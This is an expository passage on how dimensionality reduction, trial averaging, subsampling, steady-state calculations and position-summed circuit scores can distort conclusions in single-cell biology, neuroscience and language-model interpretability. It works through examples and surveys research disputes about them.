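2. Adjust each σ_i to match the *perplexity*, a setting that is roughly the number of neighbours that count. A point that divides its similarity equally among 30 others has a perplexity of exactly 30. The width σ_i is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones.
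3. Average the two directions: p_ij = (p_j|i + p_i|j) / 2n, where n is the number of points.
4. Compute similarities between positions y on the page, using a curve that falls off more slowly:

   q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_k≠l (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹

5. Move the points to minimise Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij), which measures the mismatch between the two sets of similarities. The algorithm starts from an initial arrangement, exaggerates the p values for a while so that groups form, and then makes small improvements until it gets stuck.

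*UMAP* (2018) introduced a faster method with the same general plan. It links each point to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight:

v_j|i = exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i)

Here d_ij is the distance between the points and ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP combines the two directions into v_ij = v_j|i + v_i|j − v_j|i v_i|j. The similarity on the page is w_ij = 1 / (1 + a‖y_i − y_j‖^2b), where the constants a and b control how tightly points can pack. UMAP then minimises

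−Σ [v_ij log w_ij + (1 − v_ij) log(1 − w_ij)]

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. Most pairs are not neighbours, so UMAP saves time by pushing apart only a random sample of non-neighbouring pairs at each step (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021, *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*).

### What survives and what gets lost

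Near neighbours tend to stay together because separating them carries a large penalty. In t-SNE, a pair with a similarity of p = 0.01 in the original data and q = 0.001 on the map adds 0.01 × ln 10, or 0.023, to the mismatch. The opposite error, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, adds nothing directly and matters only because the q values must add up to one, so a larger q for this pair leaves less for the others.

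Long distances have almost no influence on the map. The bell curve falls to about four millionths of its peak at a distance of 5σ, and lower still at 10σ. Both values are practically zero, so t-SNE does not necessarily draw two points 10σ apart further from each other than two points 5σ apart. UMAP gives every pair without a link a weight of exactly zero.

The map loses differences in cluster size and density because each point has its own σ. If one cluster is a copy of another at ten times the scale, its σ values are ten times as large and its similarities are the same. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) simulated two clusters of 500 points with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and UMAP drew them with similar sizes and densities.

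t-SNE can also make a weak separation look strong. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for p_j|i by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²), so the map doesn't change. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 makes them 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become 31.64 and 31.76, a difference of 0.4%. Both datasets produce the same map.

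Bergam and colleagues prove that the clusters on any t-SNE map could have come from data in which they were arbitrarily weakly separated. But they acknowledge that ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can be useful. Independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly such a constant, and t-SNE filters it out.

t-SNE also hides outliers. A point's similarities to the others add up to one however remote it is, so t-SNE has to place it near something. Bergam and colleagues prove that a large t-SNE map can't separate a point from the rest by much more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, and in practice the limit is usually far lower. When they mapped 5,050 users of a financial service, including 50 who had committed fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters in with everyone else, while PCA kept most of them apart.

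### Settings that change the picture

A low perplexity can split one group into several islands. Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, re-examined a published map of 24,985 cells from the freshwater polyp *Hydra*. At the original perplexity of 40, one type of neuron formed two islands that were not next to each other, although their gene activity was hardly distinguishable. Raising the perplexity to 230 merged the two islands.

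A higher perplexity isn't always better. When Sankaran and colleagues mapped 2,000 of the same cells, a perplexity of 80 exaggerated the gaps between the main cell types. A perplexity of 500 showed more gradual transitions between them, but put some neighbouring cells at opposite edges of the map.

The points' starting positions also affect the map. By default, UMAP starts from the eigenvector coordinates used in spectral clustering. When Sankaran and colleagues started it from random positions, natural killer cells, a type of blood cell, split into two groups on opposite sides of another cluster. The two groups shared many neighbours in the original data, so the gap between them was an artefact.

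### The elephant dispute

In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that biologists should stop exploring their data with two-dimensional maps. On average, fewer than about 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data were also among its 30 nearest on the map. When they ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the rankings on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the original data. For groups of cells that were equidistant in the original data, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest was 4 to 200 times higher on the map.

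Trajectories were also sensitive to settings. Chari and Pachter used a program that draws arrows on a map to show how cells develop, and found that changing the number of neighbours could reverse the apparent direction of development or add a pathway. When they used UMAP to flatten a rolled-up sheet, it could split the sheet into separate pieces.

Chari and Pachter's best-known demonstration was Picasso, a neural network that arranges cells in any shape the user chooses while trying to preserve the distances between them. They used it to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well the map preserved the original distances between and within cell types, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better. They concluded that such maps are counterproductive for exploring data, and that researchers should treat them as cartoons to draw after the analysis.

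Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added measures of how well a map preserves neighbourhoods and cell types, based on each cell's ten nearest neighbours.

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-component PCA |
|---|---|---|
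| Neighbours on the map that have the same cell type | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Neighbours on the map that are also neighbours in the original data | Over 15%, but under 40% | Under 5% |

A cell's neighbours on a t-SNE or UMAP map are therefore usually not its neighbours in the original data, but they are usually the same type of cell. The published cell types came from clustering, which could bias the comparison, so Lause and colleagues repeated it on simulated data with known classes. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the classes.

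Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and lose most exact neighbours, and that nobody should use map coordinates for later calculations. They disagree about whether the maps are a good source of hypotheses. Lause and colleagues think they are, if researchers test each hypothesis in the original data.

The reply refutes the claim that these maps are as arbitrary as one drawn in the shape of an elephant. It doesn't address Chari and Pachter's other measurements, or settle how far to trust a cluster on a map when the true classes are unknown. Lause and colleagues found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the original data, and they attribute this to distances being uninformative in high dimensions. But the scores would also be higher if the maps exaggerated the clusters, and the proof by Bergam and colleagues implies that we can't tell which explanation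 is right from a t-SNE map alone.

Chari and Pachter point out that common software gives the same graph of neighbours to the clustering and mapping algorithms. If the map is then coloured by cluster, a match between the colours and the layout is not independent evidence for the clusters.

### Showing the distortion on the map

Some tools mark the places where a map is unreliable. Sankaran and colleagues' package, *distortions*, estimates how much the map stretches or compresses each direction around each point and draws the result as an ellipse, much as cartographers do to show how a flat map distorts the globe. In the example with two simulated clusters, the ellipses were smaller in the wide cluster, correctly showing that a centimetre there represents a larger distance in the data. When a user hovers over a region, the package redraws nearby points to correct the local scale.

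The package also flags neighbourhoods that the map has torn apart. It groups pairs of neighbours by their original distance and looks for pairs that are unusually far apart on the map. On a map of 10,000 points from a scan of a mammoth skeleton, it flagged 425 neighbourhoods, many around the shoulders, which UMAP had pulled apart as it flattened the chest. The user sets the threshold for how much tearing counts as a problem, and Sankaran and colleagues give no rule for choosing it.

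Xia and colleagues' scDEED gives each cell a reliability score. It makes two lists of the cell's distances on the map to other cells. The first list covers the half of the other cells that are closest to it in the original data, ordered by their closeness in that data. The second covers the half that are closest on the map, ordered by their closeness there. The score is the correlation between the two lists. To find the scores expected by chance, scDEED shuffles each gene's values across cells, then maps and scores the shuffled data. It labels a cell dubious if its score is below the 5th percentile of these chance scores, and trustworthy if it is above the 95th.

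In the *Hydra* data, raising the perplexity from 40 to 230 cut the share of dubious cells from 4.77% to 0.51%. One of the two false islands had consisted of dubious cells. But a cell only has to do better than most cells with random neighbours to count as "trustworthy", so a map could have 99% trustworthy cells and still get most individual neighbours wrong.

### Islands of language-model features

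Interpretability researchers use the same methods to map the features of sparse autoencoders. Features with similar directions should end up close together. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a UMAP map with clusters for biomedical knowledge, programming, physics and other topics. Some clusters contain features that make fine distinctions between types of behaviour, but Goodfire had not yet verified that these features have distinct effects.

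Features for formatting tokens formed isolated islands on this map. Goodfire suggests this may be because their vectors are unusually long, or because the model has memorised text that recurs in every chat. If length is the reason, the islands reveal little about meaning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which maps features from a model that detects suicidal thoughts in text, sensibly treats its map as exploratory only.

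Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, checked UMAP maps of features from the language model Gemma-2-2b against a ball mapper graph, which is made by covering the original data with overlapping balls, drawing a node for each ball and linking nodes whose balls share points. Two features related to music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP misrepresented how close they were. In the model's middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters of features for everyday concepts, while the graph showed several smaller ones.

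The islands also depend on how researchers obtain the features. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) extracted features from a vision network using a method designed to account for symmetries such as rotation. These features formed clusters that largely matched families proposed earlier, such as curve detectors. Features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder at the same layer formed less distinct families.

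In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether nearby features are active in the same texts. They ran Gemma-2-2b on 50,000 documents and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in the same 256-token block. Then they clustered the features twice, once by shared activity and once by direction. The agreement between the two clusterings was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's activity cluster from its direction beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. One cluster was active mainly on code and mathematics.

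This is good evidence of a relationship, but the number of standard deviations is a poor guide to its strength. With 16,000 independent features, even a correlation of 0.1 would be about 13 standard deviations from zero. Li and colleagues also used the original directions, not positions on a map, and their pictures divide the features into only two or three large regions, so the result doesn't validate the small topical islands people pick out on a UMAP map.

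Features that are active in the same texts can still affect the output differently. Testing whether they share a function requires changing each feature's activity and checking whether features on the same island affect the output more similarly than features on different islands.

### Rules for reading a map

| Claim | How to use the map | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| These points are neighbours | Trust the general neighbourhood more than the individual pair | List the nearest neighbours in the original data |
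| These are separate groups | Treat the islands as a hypothesis | Change the settings and starting positions; cluster the original data and compare with surrogate data |
| There is a gap here | Do not assume that intermediate cases are missing | Look for torn neighbourhoods and for points in the original data that have neighbours on both sides |
| This path is a trajectory | Do not infer an order or direction from the map | Infer the path in more dimensions and compare it with measured time or another independent ordering |
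| A is closer to B than to C | Ignore distances between islands | Compute the distances in the original data |
| This group is larger, denser or more unusual | Ignore the size, density and isolation of islands | Measure spread in the original data; look for outliers there or with PCA |

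## Averaging over trials and removing time in neuroscience

Grouping, prototypes and projection leave the time axis of a recording alone. Neuroscientists shorten that axis as well, and they have three separate ways of doing so. They average over trials, which replaces many repetitions of a task with one typical course of activity. They sample or count activity at intervals longer than the delays between neurons. Or they drop the course of activity altogether and compute only its *steady state*, the level at which it would settle if the input stayed constant. Averaging can turn sudden jumps into a gradual ramp. Slow sampling can create connections that don't exist, and a steady-state formula returns an answer even for a system that never settles. (Analysts of language models face a similar choice when they pool over token positions.)

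### A ramp made of jumps

Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second after a stimulus appears, then suddenly jumps to 50. The jump comes at a different moment on each trial, and every moment between 200 and 600 ms is equally likely. At time t, a share p = (t − 200)/400 of the trials have jumped, so the average rate is

10 + 40p

This is a straight ramp. At 400 ms it passes through 30 spikes per second, a rate that occurs on no trial. The average has fallen outside its group, like the mean of the one-spike neurons that fired three spikes. (Variation in timing is also one source of the false waves in PCA.)

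The spread across trials shows the jumps. The variance of the rate is 40² × p(1 − p), which is zero at 200 ms, rises to 400 at the halfway point and returns to zero at 600 ms. If every trial followed the ramp, the variance would be zero throughout.

An experimenter records spikes rather than the underlying rate, and spikes are noisy. In a 50 ms window the neuron fires 0.5 spikes on average before the jump and 2.5 after it, so a window with one spike could come from before or after the jump. Over many trials, however, ramps and jumps produce counts with different variances. If spikes occur at random for a given rate (a Poisson process), the variance of the count for a ramp equals its mean, which is 1.5 at 400 ms. Jumps raise the variance to about 2.4. Twenty such neurons that jump together would be enough to distinguish a jump from a ramp on a single trial, because together they fire about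 10 spikes in the window before the jump and 50 after it.

A ramp in the average is also compatible with activity that neither jumps nor climbs steadily. In *drift-diffusion*, the activity x takes a step at each moment that combines a constant push μ with fresh noise:

x(t+1) = x(t) + μ + noise

The push produces the ramp. The noise accumulates, so trials spread further apart over time. The correlation across trials between the activity at two moments, s and t after the start, is √(s/t). The table compares four accounts with the same average activity, which starts to change at 200 ms. It describes the underlying rates, before the noise of individual spikes.

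| Single trials | Variance across trials | Correlation, 300 and 400 ms | Correlation, 400 and 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ramp every time | None | Undefined | Undefined |
| Ramps with different slopes | Grows with the square of time | 1 | 1 |
| One jump at a random time | Peaks halfway, then falls | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Drift-diffusion | Grows in proportion to time | 0.71 | 0.82 |

### Ramps or steps in parietal cortex

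Neuroscientists have argued over these accounts for the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey brain. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots, some of which drift together to the left or right, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Many LIP neurons respond to one region of the visual field, their *response field*. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, a 2012 review, describes the classic result. When the monkey was going to choose the target in a neuron's response field, the neuron's average activity ramped up, more steeply for stronger motion, and reached the same level for all motion strengths just before the eye movement.

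LIP seemed to be adding up evidence until there was enough to decide. Drift-diffusion would also explain why the same stimulus leads to different choices and reaction times, because the accumulated noise differs between trials. But averaging removes that noise, so the averaged ramps could not show whether it was there.

In 2015, Latimer and colleagues challenged the standard account by fitting models to the spikes of single LIP neurons on single trials. They concluded that one sudden step per trial described many of the neurons better than gradual accumulation did.

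This kind of comparison only ranks the models that the analyst supplies. If real activity wanders upwards but the ramp model is wrong about some other detail, such as how firing levels off, the step model can fit better even though the activity contains no steps. Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues (2021), in *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity*, also cite evidence that different sampling distributions could lead to opposite classifications of artificial data for which the right answer was known.

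Recording many neurons at once is more direct, but it was hard in LIP. As *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains, LIP neurons with the same response field don't lie next to one another, so older electrodes rarely recorded more than a few of them at once.

Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, used new high-density probes to record 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time in two monkeys, over eight sessions of at least 1,696 trials each. They reduced the population to a single curve per trial in three ways: a weighted sum fitted to a rising line, the first principal component (which explained 44% of the variance), and the plain average of the neurons whose response field contained one particular target (about 15% of the sample). The three methods gave similar curves for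 the same trial. This agreement matters because weights fitted to a rising line might favour ramps, and the other two methods involve no such fit.

On single trials, the curves meandered and drifted apart instead of climbing steadily. Across 5,927 trials with little or no net motion, the variance grew during the first 300 ms of the presumed accumulation, though towards the end it grew less than in proportion to time. Steinemann and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the upper threshold and the limited range of firing rates. Correlations between time points were higher later in the trial and lower when the points were further apart, close to the pattern expected from diffusion. The comparison included one adjustable parameter, however, for the share of the variance that diffusion does not explain.

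Growing variance and rising correlations don't exclude steps. The monkeys typically took more than 600 ms to respond when there was no net motion. If the jumps in the earlier example were spread over a second instead of 400 ms, the variance would still be growing after 300 ms, and the two correlations would be 0.67 and 0.76, not far from those of diffusion. The curves themselves are better evidence against steps, because they pass gradually through intermediate levels, whereas a population whose neurons all jumped together would be at either the lower or the upper level.

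Steinemann and colleagues also tested whether a single curve adequately summarizes the decision. They predicted the monkey's choice from the population's activity at each moment, about as accurately as from simulated drift-diffusion. Weights trained on the activity at 450 ms worked nearly as well at other times, so one fixed weighted sum contains most of the population's information about the choice.

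None of this shows what individual neurons do, because averaging over neurons can smooth out steps just as averaging over trials can. If 20 neurons each jump from 10 to 50 spikes per second at independent times, their average on a single trial is roughly a ramp. The standard deviation of that average around its expected course is at most about 4.5 spikes per second. Larger deviations require fluctuations shared across neurons, but even then each neuron could still change abruptly.

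Lee, Tsunada and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, built a model in which a bump of activity travels along a chain of neurons while evidence arrives and stays in place when the evidence stops. A separate population reads out the bump's position. The total activity of this population ramps up, while some of its neurons appear to step and others to ramp. Lee and colleagues know of no direct evidence for such a chain in perceptual decisions. Still, their model shows that some neurons can step while the population ramps, so finding one is not evidence against the other.

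The single curve may also be specific to the usual task, in which one eye movement reports both that the monkey has decided and what it has decided. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated these reports in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*. Their monkeys first looked at a neutral target to signal that they had finished deciding, and only later looked at one of two choice targets. The decision process then involved distinct but coordinated representations in parietal cortex.

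### Two areas with the same average

The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements, receives signals from LIP. During the dot task, its average activity closely resembles LIP's, apart from a large burst just before the eye movement, so researchers had thought that both areas might accumulate evidence.

Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023), in *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, recorded from LIP and the colliculus at the same time and found that their activity differed on single trials. LIP activity wandered, as in drift-diffusion. Colliculus activity came in short bursts, and on 10.4% of trials there was a burst without an eye movement after it. These extra bursts came at unpredictable times, so they disappeared from the average. A brief pulse of extra motion also affected LIP for several hundred milliseconds but the colliculus only fleetingly.

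Stine and colleagues suspected that the colliculus detects when LIP activity is high enough to end the decision. To test this, they used a drug to silence part of the colliculus on one side. Decisions in favour of the affected target took 0.18 seconds longer, compared with 0.05 seconds longer when the monkey was told where to look. In a model fitted to the behaviour, the threshold for choosing that target rose by 31.9%, compared with 6.6% after an injection of salt water. LIP activity just before the decision was also higher, at 26.4 spikes per second instead of 20.6.

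This is strong evidence that the two areas have different functions, because the drug had the effects expected from a raised threshold. It does not independently confirm drift-diffusion in LIP, because the papers by Stine and Steinemann probably rely on the same recordings. They share authors and report the same range of LIP neurons per session.

### Half ramps, half steps

Hamilos and colleagues faced the same question about activity that changes over seconds. They trained mice to wait at least 3.3 seconds after a cue before licking for juice, and used an optical fibre to measure the activity of dopamine neurons. The average signal ramped up during the wait, steeply before early licks and slowly before late ones. When they fitted ramp and step models to single trials, the ramp model fitted better on about half of the trials and the step model on the other half.

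A split like this could mean that there are two kinds of trial, or that fitting the models can't distinguish ramps from jumps. Hamilos and colleagues therefore tested predictions that differ between the two. If the signal climbs steadily and reaches its final level when the mouse licks, at time T, it crosses 40% of that level at 0.4T and 80% at 0.8T. A jump crosses both levels at once. The slope of crossing time against lick time should therefore be steeper for higher levels if the signal ramps, and the same for all levels if it jumps. The slopes for a low, a middle and a high level were 0.46, 0.70 and 0.82.

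The variance was also evidence against jumps. Among trials with similar lick times, jumps should make the variance peak when half of the trials have jumped. Instead, the variance fell during the wait and was lowest at the lick.

Hamilos and colleagues also found the best-fitting moment for a step on each trial, lined up the trials at those moments and averaged them. Real steps would have produced a clean step. The result was a brief spike on top of a ramp. Small deflections appeared at the same moment in muscle recordings and in a control dye that doesn't respond to neural activity, so many of the apparent steps were probably caused by movement. (Some kind of spike is almost guaranteed, because the fit tends to choose moments when noise happened to push the signal up. With many separately recorded neurons, an analyst can avoid this by locating the steps in half of them and averaging the other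 half.)

Together these tests favour gradual change, but they used the combined light from many neurons, so individual neurons could still change in steps. Artificially raising or lowering the activity of the dopamine neurons moved the typical lick about 0.2 seconds earlier or later, which shows that their activity influences timing whether it changes gradually or in steps on single trials.

### Skipping time steps

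A recording can also be too slow for the system. Suppose that neuron A drives B and B drives C, each with a delay of one time step:

B(t+1) = A(t)
C(t+1) = B(t)

A's activity is random and unrelated from one step to the next. If the experimenter records only every second step, the data obey

C(t+2) = A(t)

The previous sample of A predicts C perfectly, so A appears to drive C directly. B appears to have no connections, because the value of A that determined it fell between two samples. An experimenter who trusted this diagram would expect silencing B to have no effect on C, but it would remove C's only input.

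*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule. When the recording keeps one step in every u, an arrow from X to Y appears if and only if the true network contains a path of exactly u links from X to Y. Paths from a unit to itself count too.

Links faster than the sampling can also look simultaneous. This can happen if A has some memory, so that A(t+1) = 0.8A(t) + noise, while B(t+1) = A(t) as before. When every second step is missing, the unrecorded value of A between two samples affects both A and B at the next sample. A and B at the same moment then have a correlation of 0.62, even after accounting for the previous sample. This correlation has no direction in time, so it might look like an instantaneous influence of either neuron on the other. Under Hyttinen and colleagues' rule, such a link appears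 whenever paths of equal length, shorter than u, lead from one unit to both of the linked units.

More data of the same kind may not help. Consider two neurons that excite only each other and two that excite only themselves, all with a weight of 0.9. Over two steps, each neuron in either pair depends on its own earlier value with a weight of 0.81, and not on the other neuron's. If the noise is equally strong in all of them, recordings that capture only every second step are statistically identical for the two circuits, however long the recordings are.

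Hyttinen and colleagues' method therefore returns all the fine-scale networks that fit the data. It assumes that influences take exactly one step and do not change over time, that the recording includes every common cause, and that effects along different paths never cancel exactly. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023) prove in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* that further assumptions make it possible to recover a unique network. The most important is that every variable influences its own future. Each unrecorded value then affects the next recorded value of the same variable, and the method uses this effect to separate direct links from indirect ones. The assumption excludes the pair of neurons that excite only each other. Whether it is reasonable depends on the system and can't be determined from the data.

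Functional MRI is especially prone to this problem because it usually takes one picture of the brain every second or two, while neurons pass signals within milliseconds. Hyttinen and colleagues tested their method on data that kept at least one time step in five, whereas functional MRI would skip hundreds of steps between pictures. In a network with many loops, paths hundreds of steps long connect almost everything to almost everything else, so we can learn little about the wiring from the arrows.

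Slow processes present the same problem if measurements are infrequent enough. Liu and colleagues analysed the shrinkage of brain regions in Alzheimer's disease. Doctors commonly monitor this with an MRI scan every six months, but the disease can progress faster than that. A method that ignored the gaps between scans produced links that contradict clinical studies, while Liu and colleagues' own method produced a network that agreed well with those studies.

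Some methods for brain imaging avoid defining influence in terms of the scan interval. *Spectral dynamic causal modeling* describes models in which the influence of region 2 on region 1 is a rate, a₁₂, in the equation

dx₁/dt = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂

The rate is how quickly x₁ changes in response to x₂ if everything else stays fixed. The definition no longer depends on the scanner, though the analyst still has to infer fast events from slow measurements.

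Equations of this kind suggest a way to tell direct links from indirect ones by varying the sampling interval, Δ. Over a short interval, the effect of a direct link from A to B is approximately a_BA Δ, and the effect of A on C through B is approximately ½ a_BA a_CB Δ². Halving the interval therefore halves a direct effect but cuts a two-link effect to a quarter. If both rates are 10 per second, going from 20 to 10 ms reduces the direct effect from 0.2 to 0.1 and the indirect one from 0.02 to 0.005. The check works only if the shortest interval is brief compared with the time it takes activity to pass from one neuron to the next.

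### Counting in wide bins

Analysts often add up spikes in time bins, which uses every time step instead of skipping some. The consequences are different. Dong, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance*, work them out for financial data, but the derivation applies to any linear system with one-step delays. Write X(t) for the list of activities, W for the matrix of weights and e(t) for the noise:

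X(t) = W X(t−1) + e(t)

Averaging both sides over a bin of k steps gives

X̄ = W X̄ + ē − W (X_end − X_start) / k

where the bars denote averages over the bin, X_end is the activity at the bin's last step, and X_start is the activity just before the bin begins. As long as activity stays bounded, the last term shrinks as the bin gets wider, which leaves

X̄ = W X̄ + ē

The delay is gone, and the neurons seem to influence one another instantly. But W is still the original matrix, so wide bins keep the chain from A through B to C that skipping destroyed. If each neuron has its own noise, A and C are unrelated once the analyst accounts for B. The bins do lose the order of events. Correlations alone can't distinguish this chain from one that runs from C to A, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as an intervention, to find the direction. The derivation also assumes linearity, which real neurons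 satisfy only approximately.

Repeating an analysis with several bin widths can expose a delay that the binning created. If B seems to follow A by one bin whether the bins are 10, 20 or 50 ms wide, the delay reflects the choice of bin width. A real delay of 20 ms would be two bins long with 10 ms bins, and with 50 ms bins A and B would mostly fall in the same bin.

### Jumping to the end

Solving the last equation for X̄ gives X̄ = (I − W)⁻¹ ē, where I is the identity matrix. The same formula, with a constant input in place of the noise, gives the steady state of the network. This replaces the network's activity over time with one calculation, which can be wrong about anything that happens before the activity settles.

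A loop of two units is enough to see this. Unit a receives a constant input of 1 and excites b, and b inhibits a, both with strength g:

a(t+1) = 1 − g b(t)
b(t+1) = g a(t)

At the steady state neither value changes, so a = 1 − g²a, which gives a = 1/(1 + g²). For g = 0.8 this is 0.61. Starting from zero, a takes the values 1, 1, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.77 over the first five steps. If another neuron fires whenever a exceeds 0.9, it will fire straight away, although we would predict from the steady state alone that it never fires.

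For g = 1.1 the formula gives 0.45, which looks just as reasonable, but the loop never gets there. Every two steps, the distance between a and its supposed steady state changes sign and grows by a factor of g², or 1.21. After 100 steps, a is about −6,200. (Real neurons have no negative rates and can't fire without limit, so a real circuit of this kind would probably oscillate.)

We can predict the problem from the eigenvalues of W, because a network that updates in steps settles only if they all have an absolute value below 1. The loop's eigenvalues are the imaginary numbers ig and −ig, which have an absolute value of g, so the loop settles when g is 0.8 but not when g is 1.1.

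The right test depends on how the model treats time. Many models of neural activity use a continuous equation,

τ dr/dt = −r + W r + s

where r is the activity, s the input and τ a time constant. It has the same steady state, but it settles whenever the real parts of the eigenvalues are below 1. For the loop they are zero, so the continuous version reaches 0.45 when g = 1.1, and would settle at any other strength too. The versions differ because inhibition in the stepped loop arrives late. If inhibition in a real circuit has a substantial delay, passing the continuous test is not enough.

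### Influence across a whole fly

Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, applied a steady-state formula to a connectome of roughly 160,000 neurons, which covers a fruit fly's brain and its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. They wanted to know how strongly any neuron could influence any other, including over indirect routes. To find out, they simulated a constant input to one neuron in the continuous equation and calculated the final activity of all the others:

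r = (I − W)⁻¹ s = s + W s + W² s + W³ s + …

The formula adds up the terms of the series, where W s contains the effects over one synaptic link, W² s those over two, and so on. Each weight in W is the share of a neuron's input synapses that come from a given partner. If A supplies half of B's synapses and B supplies a fifth of C's, the route from A through B contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to C. Influence falls off roughly exponentially with distance, so Bates and colleagues took its logarithm and added a constant to avoid negative scores. The matrix formula was fast enough to score about 24 billion pairs.

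They made the network stable by rescaling W until its largest real eigenvalue was 0.99. Because they treated all weights as positive, no other eigenvalue has a larger absolute value, so the network must settle. The choice of 0.99 matters because the pattern of activity that belongs to this eigenvalue ends up at 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 times its input, whereas with 0.9 it would be 10 times. The pattern also takes about 100τ to build up. With a time constant of 10 ms, the network would need at least a second to approach its steady state, and a fly can react much faster than that. Repeating the calculation with a smaller eigenvalue would show which scores depend on this slow build-up.

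Treating all weights as positive also changes the calculated effect of loops. With both strengths at 0.99, the loop of a and b has a steady state of 0.5 when b inhibits a, but the formula gives 50 if it counts the inhibition as excitation. Bates and colleagues leave out the signs because they don't know the sign of many connections, and because inhibitory cells can also drive behaviour by releasing other neurons from inhibition.

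Their main validation compared the scores with neuron ranks from an older simulation, in which activity spreads randomly through the network and a neuron's rank reflects how many layers it is from the starting neurons. The two agreed closely (R² = 0.94) when both started from the smell receptors in another fly's connectome. This supports using the score as a measure of distance in the network, but it doesn't test whether the score predicts real activity, since both methods use the same synapse counts and would share any errors in them. In the new connectome, only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified neuron on both sides.

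Bates and colleagues concluded from the scores that the neurons controlling muscles, glands and internal organs receive their strongest influence mostly from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. This is a conclusion about relative distance, which the measure is suited to, and they support it with examples of fairly direct connections. They also warn that the scores do not demonstrate functional connections and cannot replace experiments, and that no score, however high, guarantees an important interaction.

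Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, likewise note that a connectome shows the paths by which neurons can affect one another but not how strongly they do so in a living fly. They propose combining the connectome with experiments that perturb neurons, to estimate these strengths in a linear model instead of assuming that they follow synapse counts.

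## Merging token positions in language-model circuits

Software that searches a language model for circuits often drops the order of the tokens, much as a steady-state formula drops the order in which signals arrive. It scores each connection between components at every token position, adds up the scores, and uses the total to keep or discard the connection at all positions. The resulting diagram shows which components pass information to which others, but not at which token positions.

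### Scoring a connection

The direct way to test a connection is to patch it alone with its value from another prompt, but this takes a separate run for every connection. For the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues counted about 590,000 connections in GPT-2 and 26 million in the larger Llama-3-8B, treating each position separately (*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, 2025).

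*Edge attribution patching* estimates all of these effects together. For a connection from u to v,

score = (z_u* − z_u) · ∇_v M

Here z_u is the sender's output on the original prompt and z_u* is its output on the other prompt. M is the measure of behaviour, usually the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. The gradient ∇_v M is how fast M changes with each number in the receiver's input. If the patch changes the sender's output by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.4), the score is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the patch should raise M by about 0.6. Scoring every connection takes only one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute gradients. The estimate assumes that M changes linearly, so it can be far off when the patch makes a large change.

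Researchers usually want a circuit for a task instead of a single sentence, so they average scores over hundreds of prompts. The prompts seldom line up, because the sixth token may be a name in one and part of a place in another. Adding up the scores over positions avoids the problem by giving each prompt one number per connection. (A diagram traced for a single prompt has nothing to align and can keep every position.)

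### What the sum hides

If a connection scores +100 at one position and −95 at another, its scores add up to 5, and it ranks below a connection that scores 2 at each of ten positions, for a total of 20. Haklay and colleagues call this *cancellation*. Adding absolute values instead prevents this error, because the first connection then totals 195. But it doesn't prevent *overestimation*, in which many small effects outrank a decisive one. A connection that scores 2 at each of ten positions still ranks above one that scores 15 at a single position and zero elsewhere.

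The total of 5 is correctly calculated. Because the estimates are linear, it is the predicted effect of patching the connection at all positions at once, which a researcher needs to know before removing the connection everywhere. But it is a poor guide to how the model uses the connection, just as an average link of zero poorly describes two units with weights of 0.6 and −0.6. Ten effects of 2 also correctly add up to 20. Calling that an overestimate makes sense if the goal is a small circuit and every extra position adds to its size.

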